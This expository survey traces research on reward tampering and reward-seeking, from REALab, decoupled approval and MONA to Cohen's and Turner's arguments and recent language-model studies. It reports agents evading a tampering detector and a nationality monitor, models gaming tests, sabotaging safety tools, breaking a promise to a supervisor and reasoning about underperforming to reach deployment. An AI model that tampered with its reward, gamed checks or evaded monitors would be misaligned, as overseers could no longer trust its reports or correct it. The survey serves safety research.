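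*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six things an agent might tamper with: the reward signal, the reward function, an observation, the process that produces observations, a belief, and the process that updates beliefs. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for believing a room is tidy could edit the memory that holds that belief. Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four in Aslanides's maze software, where agents tampered consistently if they planned far enough ahead. They did not test the two that involve beliefs, which matter most for Hibbard's proposal.

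### Rewards made of blocks

All of these agents know, or can work out, what tampering would do for them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) tests what learning systems would do, using a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent only through physical objects. The distance between two blocks stores the current reward. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, while moving the other makes every later reading wrong.

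In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. A standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving the blocks changed the reading far more than any apple could.

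In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this world to test a repair that changes ordinary training in two ways. First, an overseer rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to maximise only the immediate rating. This removes the reason to set up tampering in advance. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

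The second change is easiest to see in the work-or-press system. Suppose the overseer rates work at 0.6 and pressing at 0, and each press adds 1 to whatever rating arrives next. If the system gets a rating for the action it took, pressing appears to be worth 1 and work 0.6, so training pushes it towards pressing by 0.4p(1 − p), as before. If it asks about an independently chosen action, a press is equally likely to inflate the rating of either one. On average, pressing gets 0 + p and work gets 0.6 + p. The average push towards pressing is

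p(1 − p) × [(0 + p) − (0.6 + p)] = −0.6p(1 − p)

so the system learns to work. The inflation cancels in the same way as a baseline. Uesato and colleagues proved this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every rating the agent might ask for in a given state.

A harder case is tampering that improves only its own rating, such as an action that persuades the overseer that it is good. If each press added 1 only to ratings of pressing, the push toward pressing would be p(1 − p)(p − 0.6), where p is the probability of pressing. Training would still discourage pressing in a system that rarely did it, but would reinforce it in one that pressed more than 60% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method could tolerate this kind of corruption as long as the agent seldom chose it, but they left the proof for later.

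In the experiments, an episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. The approval methods came in Q-learning and policy-gradient versions.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
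| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that no block could affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing from doing so. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and came within about 7% of the return. Short-sightedness alone prevented much of the tampering. Agents trained with ordinary approval mostly gathered apples, but grabbed a block when their route happened to pass one.

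The detector result is more worrying, because a designer watching only the detector might think that the problem was going away. The detector penalized the agent for tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. It stopped 98% of episodes with a standard agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

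Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the overseer and trained it beforehand on the true rewards. The results therefore show that decoupling protects good feedback from tampering, but not that people could provide feedback of that quality, or enough of it. Decoupling can also make overseers' work harder, since they must judge actions whose results they never see. A language model that grades its own work is a further test of the idea, because designers can keep those grades out of the reward.

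Kumar and colleagues thought that tampering was most likely when the agent has to interact with the feedback mechanism to do its job. A personal assistant, for example, has to talk to the person who rates it, while a robot can stack boxes without interacting with its supervisor.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the short-sighted half of this design and applied it to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

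reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how much this step helps later

and later rewards have no effect on the training of earlier steps. The target is what they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward and neither would be enough alone. Using a causal diagram, they proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

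The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose purpose it can't see. A setup move that looks pointless then earns no reward, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the first step, the model earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model in its prompt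 that it was a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, checked the rewrites for any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged it. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which is good evidence that it was using them. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the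 swap did not affect its performance.

A simple grid experiment tested tampering more directly. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. Agents that planned further ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in for twice the reward, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's estimates, the fully short-sighted agent became less reliable, but an agent that looked a few steps ahead could still do the task without blocking the camera.

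The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned.

This requirement is also the method's main drawback, because an agent that learns only from an overseer's foresight will struggle to find good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems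 of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

### From objectives to trained networks

Most of these proofs start from an objective and work out what an agent that pursued it well would do. Everitt and colleagues say that they consider only whether the objective is right, not whether the trained system ends up pursuing it. A trained network can fall short of the predicted behavior or go beyond it. Metoyer's agents with a reset action almost never learned the task that an ideal agent would have finished. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a language model may carry out hacks that MONA never rewarded if it could already plan over many steps before MONA training and its developers have given it a character with goals of its own.

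Uesato and colleagues found that even the learning method's objective can be hard to identify. They ran decoupled Q-learning with and without a correction for how often the agent asked about each action. The feedback was the same in both cases, but the uncorrected version could settle on tampering. In the apple task, it tampered in 19% of episodes, compared with 12% for the corrected version. They therefore analysed the updates themselves, as Williams had done for REINFORCE, without assuming that the agent had a utility function. They thought analysing the trained networks might be better still, but whether this was possible was an open problem.

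## The dispute over whether trained systems want reward, 2021–2023

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether systems trained with reward would maximise it. Proofs about what a reward maximiser would do apply to a trained system only if it maximises reward. If trained systems do, any capable enough system that learned from reward can be expected to wirehead, but otherwise wireheading may be a problem mainly for ideal agents such as AIXI.

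### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, knowledge and language, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To minimise its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Nobody rewards these abilities separately, but the squirrel's world is complicated enough that it can't keep its hunger low without them.

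The choice of reward matters little on this view. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. They also give a real example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that got a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences in Go.

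If Silver and colleagues are right, reward can produce understanding, but only the understanding that the environment requires. The best policy in the work-or-press system is to press for ever, which requires almost none. They also define the reward signal as part of the environment, so an agent might learn to affect how that signal is produced.

"Reward Is Enough" describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which, according to a footnote, might be "judged by occasional human inspection". The robot could score well by cleaning, by hiding the mess before each inspection or by winning over the inspector. All three require perception, memory and planning. The paper's hypothesis could therefore be true of a robot that understood a great deal, including the inspector's habits, but left the kitchen dirty.

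Silver and colleagues distinguished this hypothesis from a second claim, that agents which learn by trial and error in a rich environment will in practice acquire these abilities. They did not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they granted that one can build environments where learning fails. Metoyer's grid world with a reset action seems to be such an environment. The second claim is easier to test, because if an agent earned a high reward without some ability, a defender of the first could always reply that the environment had not required it.

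Critics mostly attacked the word "enough". *Reward is not enough* (2022) discussed the kitchen robot example and suggested that the original paper might have been deliberately provocative. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, objected to relying on a single number. Neither objection does much to address the problem of an agent that maximises its reward too well.

### The box and the camera

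Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to take over its reward channel even if its designers had measured exactly the right thing. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

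In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent must learn from experience what determines its reward, and at least two models fit everything it has seen. Reward equals the number on the box in the distal model, and the number that reaches the camera in the proximal model. The two models make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

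The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by showing the camera a slip of paper with a different number on it. The reward will match the number on the slip, because the learning algorithm receives whatever the camera sees. This result contradicts the distal model, and under the proximal model the best plan is to control the camera's view. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a confusion between a message and what it refers to. The designers send a high reward to mean that the world is going well, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the goal. As they say, "no observation can refute that".

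Ring and Orseau's reward agent was defined to maximize its reward signal. Cohen's agent starts out unsure what the signal stands for, much like Dewey's value learner, and its experience leads it towards the wrong answer. The argument depends on six assumptions, and in the interview Cohen described cases where most of them fail.

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that a fixed policy can do without working out the goal as it goes |
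| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box over the camera | A chess program |
| Testing the two models costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its range of actions is wide enough to include some way of gaining control | An agent that can only show text to an operator sealed in a room with it, and whose goals end when the door opens |
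| A much more capable agent will beat a less capable one if winning is possible | Cohen offered none |

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test and then favour the camera, while the last two make that preference dangerous. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explained that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people, so it would compete with everyone else for energy. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, whose title gives his conclusion, Cohen later assigned probabilities to the assumptions. These probabilities are personal judgements, and a reader who doubts one assumption can reach a much lower figure.

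Even an agent that thinks the proximal model unlikely may find it worth testing. Suppose that work earns 0.6 a step, that controlling the camera earns 1, and that testing takes one step, which earns 1 if the proximal model is right and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives the proximal model probability q and has T steps left gains by testing if

q > 3/(3 + 2T)

With one step left, the test is worthwhile only if q exceeds 60%. The threshold falls to 23% with five steps left and 0.15% with a thousand. An agent that thought the proximal model a billion times less likely than the distal one would need about 1.5 billion steps left to make the test worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off. Including it would raise all these thresholds.

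The argument depends mostly on the assumption about bias. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "reward comes from a computer on Earth that records a win", so the program would never test the second idea. An agent that works in the physical world already has to represent cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

The interviewers asked whether designers could hold up slips of paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. That model would be more complicated, though, and he thought it was worth finding out whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering the proximal model.

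### What reward does to a policy

Cohen's agent treats reward as information about its goal, but reward is also used to change the system that receives it. In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx set out two demands on reward: it should supply signals for updating an agent, and it should be what the agent tries to achieve. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in 2022 that the first does not imply the second. His slogan was that reward is not the optimisation target.

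Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The system need not contain any explicit representation of reward. His argument concerned policy gradient methods and had roughly four premises:

1. Reward changes a policy's parameters so that the computations which led to it become more common. Nothing in this process requires the policy to represent reward or value it.
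2. Early in training, those computations are mostly about the task. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is responding to rubbish and bins.
3. A realistic system doesn't try every possible action, so it may never tamper with its reward during training.
4. By the time the system understands what tampering would do, it has other goals. It can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it press more and tidy less, so it decides not to.

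The work-or-press system illustrates the third premise, because training never pushes it towards a button it has not pressed. Turner accepted that an accidental press early in training would be reinforced, and advised keeping the button away from the system until it could foresee what pressing it would do. After that, the argument depends on the fourth premise, which describes an agent like the one in Everitt and colleagues' grid that judged the future by its current reward function. That agent avoided correction. A robot that wants tidy rooms might likewise take the button away from its designers so that they could not give it a different goal.

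One objection is that training selects systems for high reward, so it should also select for wanting reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more directly about other things.

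Another objection relies on theorems showing that some learning methods always find the best policy. Turner pointed out that these theorems assume a learner that explores everything. Such a learner would eventually travel across the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough, but a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

### The agent that ran right

An experiment from the year before supports part of Turner's case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

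An agent that wanted reward would have gone for the coin, and so would an agent with the intended goal. These agents had learned something that correlated with both during training. The failure also differs from reward hacking because it reduced the agents' reward.

Success rates alone would have hidden much of this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

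Langosco and colleagues also looked at the value function, which estimated future reward during training. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the positions with the highest estimates would have stayed at the wall, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The same training had tied the value function's estimates to the wall and the policy to moving right, and neither to the coin.

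In another of their games, agents got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were twice as many as they could use. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they already had.

More varied training largely fixed the coin problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in new levels. Varied training works here because agents are rewarded for reaching the coin even when it isn't at the wall. It would backfire with the box and the camera, because there the reward depends on what the camera sees.

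Cohen took the coin result as a sign of the agents' limited ability. In the Hear This Idea interview, he said that an advanced agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and change its behaviour according to the reward, although he noted that agents in such experiments may no longer receive any. Even with a reward, the CoinRun agents could not have compared hypotheses during a level, because their networks kept no memory from one step to the next. The experiment shows that training on reward need not produce a desire for reward, but it provides little evidence about systems that work out their goals as they go.

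### Replies to Turner

Cohen's main reply was that a system whose goal is fixed in advance cannot do some tasks well. Suppose an agent has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use something it observes, such as the score, to find out what each game requires. The agent treats that observation as evidence about its goal, whatever the observation is called, and may be able to interfere with it. Cohen made the same point elsewhere, arguing that advanced agents will probably have to test several models of which events lead to reinforcement, or they will fail at certain tasks.

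He thought the dispute was partly verbal, because saying that a chess program wants to win describes the same behaviour as saying that it believes reward comes from winning. He preferred the second description because it makes clear how strongly the program must be biased towards one explanation of its reward. He also expected the comparison with evolution to fail. Evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed, but a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations it has simulated but never encountered.

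Planning systems raise a separate problem for Turner's argument. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns from past rewards to predict future ones and searches for moves with good predicted results. Such a system could choose to tamper with its reward without ever having done so before, if it correctly predicted the reward that tampering would bring. Turner agreed that AIXI would wirehead, but thought it a poor guide to real systems. He suspected that much depends on how heavily a system relies on search when it acts.

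Steve Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience to study AI safety, had taken an intermediate view. He noted that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if agents plan to maximise future reward. In his account, an agent judges plans with a value function learned from past rewards. A person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still not want it, because their present values rate the plan badly. Taking the drug may change those values.

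This makes experience of tampering important, but it doesn't guarantee that an inexperienced agent is safe. A value function can rate a plan highly because it resembles things in the training data. If the value function started out as a language model, it might give a high rating to a plan described as typing a command that makes one feel wonderful. It can also rate a plan highly when the plan doesn't lead to reward. For example, a planner that used the CoinRun value function would head for the wall.

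Language models also weaken Turner's case because they have read about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In 2022 Turner had assumed that a system would learn its tasks long before it learned about reward, so that such thoughts would come too late to become its main motive. By 2025 he had given up this part of the argument and thought reward-seeking more likely than before, partly because models might learn from their reading that clever machines seek reward, and then do the same. He still expected that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimiser by itself.

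### What would count against each side

Cohen's argument predicts that an agent which plans far ahead, understands its sensors and can easily test them will do so, and will then try to maximize the number the camera reads. Such an agent would be evidence against the argument if it saw its reward follow the slip of paper and still tried to raise the number on the box. An agent that leaves the camera alone because it has never thought of using the slip is not a counterexample. Without a separate check of what the agent understands, a defender of the argument could dismiss every failed prediction by saying that the agent was not advanced enough.

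Turner predicts that trained systems will mostly keep doing what training reinforced, even when they know how to get the reward without doing it. In 2025 he specified a result that would prove him wrong. A system would have to choose reward over the task, by interfering with the reward signal, more than 70% of the time in a wide range of tasks. This behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or examples that told the system to maximise reward. Finding an unintended solution, as the boat did by circling for points, would not count.

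That standard is demanding, because a system that tampered in 30% of cases would not refute the prediction, even though nobody could trust its scores. Turner also set a stricter test, meant to rule out imitation. One way to meet it would be to get the same result from a model that had never read about AI.

On Byrnes's account, tampering should usually be rare until a system has experienced its effects, and more common afterwards. A system that started tampering as soon as it read how to would fit Cohen's account better, unless its reading had already led its value function to favour reward.

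Even seeing a system seize its reward channel would not show whether Cohen or Turner was right, because a robot that only wanted tidy rooms might do the same to avoid retraining. The system's next actions would be more informative. Cohen's agent would set its reward to the maximum and guard it, while the robot would leave the reward button alone and go back to tidying.

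## Language models that aim at the grader, 2024–2026

Turner and Cohen had few trained systems to argue about, and most of those played simple games. Language models offer better evidence because many write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search that reasoning for references to the grader. A model is reward-seeking if it chooses its behaviour according to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may just have a narrow habit, like the boat that circled for points. But a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards honest work.

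### Learning to cheat

In an early test of how far cheating might spread, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of easily gamed tasks, each more serious than the last (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024). In the first, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then tested it on a task they had left out of training, in which it could reach the code that computed its reward.

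The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model to behave well on the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

Unlike the work-or-press system, a language model can apply what it learned from one kind of cheating to another kind it has never tried. But the researchers arranged the tasks to lead towards tampering, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would cause it.

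In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found many cases of reward hacking in models that nobody had deliberately trained to hack. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, where it could see how the tasks were scored, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a larger and more varied set. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes interfered with the timing instead. METR asked it ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, which suggests that it could identify the behaviour as unwanted, at least when asked.

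MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how learning to hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable. Once the model hacked successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its behaviour worsened on all six other tests they ran.

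*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that these models sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitors, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues, although none of the programming tasks had rewarded this behavior. When the researchers asked one model to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time.

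When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The result suggests that the harm came mostly from learning to do something the model took to be forbidden, and much less from the cheating itself. Anthropic already uses the technique to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*.

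Ordinary safety training, which used standard conversations, worked less well. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training may simply not have generalised from conversations to agentic work. IBTimes UK gives a more complicated explanation, that the model had learned to behave when it sensed that someone was watching.

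In further research that Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training again went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These experiments show that hacking can spread and bring other bad behaviour with it. They show less clearly whether the models were aiming at the grader, because a model that has come to see itself as a cheat would also misbehave in many settings, whatever it believed about how it was scored.

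### Thinking about the scorer

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3's reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make it more capable, before any safety training. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. They use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given.

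Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers want. Over this stretch, the share of samples on these tests that included a remark that the model might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. On tests of ability, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense increased on both kinds of test.

The model also searched more often for the grader it assumed was there. Its thinking could be hard to follow because it used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work. It used them this way more often as training went on.

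Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, where the model recorded values above a permitted limit and had to decide whether to falsify its logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

Incentives did affect how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In another test, the researchers told it that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a possible reason to do badly on purpose, and this reasoning about evaluation increased over training. They found no such increase when they told it instead that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

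But successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments. Thinking about the grader could help the model even when it did not hack, just as a student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may write a better answer without cheating. Training would then reinforce those thoughts along with the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study and found no misaligned behaviour. They saw no sign that the model had adopted a villain's persona.

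OpenAI's later training, including its safety training, had mixed effects. On a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of samples with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. But on the falsified logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

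The last result may be a success, or the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down while continuing to act on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in real use. They confirmed it in roughly 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and in 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Giving a model false beliefs

Written reasoning can also overstate the grader's influence, since a model may think about its grader at length and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

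The obvious way to test whether a model aims at the grader is to describe the grader in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one case, a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 (a copy of the model saved partway through training) for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. But models often treat such information as suspect. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

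The researchers instead trained the belief into the model. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks, that took an invented fact for granted, and then trained the model they were studying to predict this text. In one set of documents, the invented fact might be that OpenAI's graders give higher marks to programs that use list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model responding to it, so the model they were studying could not copy the behaviour.

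A single belief was not enough. In early trials, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders. When the documents said EU law favored comprehensions, the model concluded that the leaders must support EU law, and used comprehensions. A model that was trying to help its users might likewise assume that they shared the grader's preferences.

Each training set described a grader and users with opposite preferences. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, these preferences were reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. If the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' preferences do, the first copy should use comprehensions more than the second.

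The researchers compared the copies using log-odds:

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

grader gap = log-odds of comprehensions when the grader wants them − log-odds of comprehensions when the other party wants them

A positive gap means the model favours the grader, and zero means it favours neither party. Plain percentages would understate changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, whereas a rise from 50% to 60% increases them by only half. The researchers added one imaginary case of each kind to every count, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would otherwise make the gap infinite.

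Besides list-building, the experiments used two other choices of programming style: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. These were chosen because neither has a correct answer. The experiments set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, which served as a control because it was expected to have little influence on a model.

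### Checks on models with known aims

The measure might point to the grader whatever a model's aim, so the researchers tested it on three models whose aims they had set. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and told it to act on behalf of the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the edited runs.

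On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the rival was the user, the two copies of the model trained to please the grader differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions.

The model meant to please users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues argue that the training had not worked well on this model, and that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Both explanations are plausible, and the training had at least moved the model towards users. But the researchers had built these models to provide known answers, and the check is weaker if a wrong result can be blamed on the model.

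For a second check, the researchers used models they had not trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, on programming tasks that they could pass by changing the tests. On short tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

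The invented documents never mentioned changing tests. If these models had learned only to change tests, their choice of quotation marks and loops should not have depended on the grader. This dependence is some of the best evidence that reward hacking can turn into a more general tendency to aim for whatever the grader rewards.

### A promise to the supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

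The average grader gap grew as training went on, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between users, leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing the documents, their response to all the parties should have grown, not just their response to the grader. The grader gap's increase was clearest on the short tasks and on the promise test described below, while the evidence on two other sets was mixed.

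Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then got a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The researchers counted how often it made the promise and then broke it.

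| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the late checkpoint's rose nearly 70-fold. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure, but it decided that the grader would be running tests and broke the promise. In the test with falsified logs, the belief also made a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

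The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents, so those documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The other copy's behavior did change. It kept its promise because it thought the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that its developers' leaders did not.

This result shows that beliefs about the grader can strongly influence a model from a real training run at a leading company. It doesn't refute Turner's earlier argument that training a system on reward need not make reward its goal, because the checkpoint never had to choose between doing the task and tampering with its reward.

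### Limits and objections

All four checkpoints came from a single training run and predate safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. But the original gpt-oss-120b also sided with the grader, so the tendency is not limited to unfinished models. The tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues did not test some sources of guidance that a model might follow, such as OpenAI's published specification for model behavior.

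Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents merely discussing Claude's tendency to hack made the model hack more or less often, depending on their content. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing how models behave, but both sets of their documents still made the early checkpoint keep its promise more often than before, probably because both discussed honesty at length. Comparing two copies of the model removes such a side effect only if it is about the same size in each.

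One reader objected that OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to have a strict policy on quotation marks, so a model might ignore their supposed wishes for reasons unrelated to reward. This could inflate the grader gap at every checkpoint, but it does not easily explain why the gap grew, unless later checkpoints were better at spotting an implausible document.

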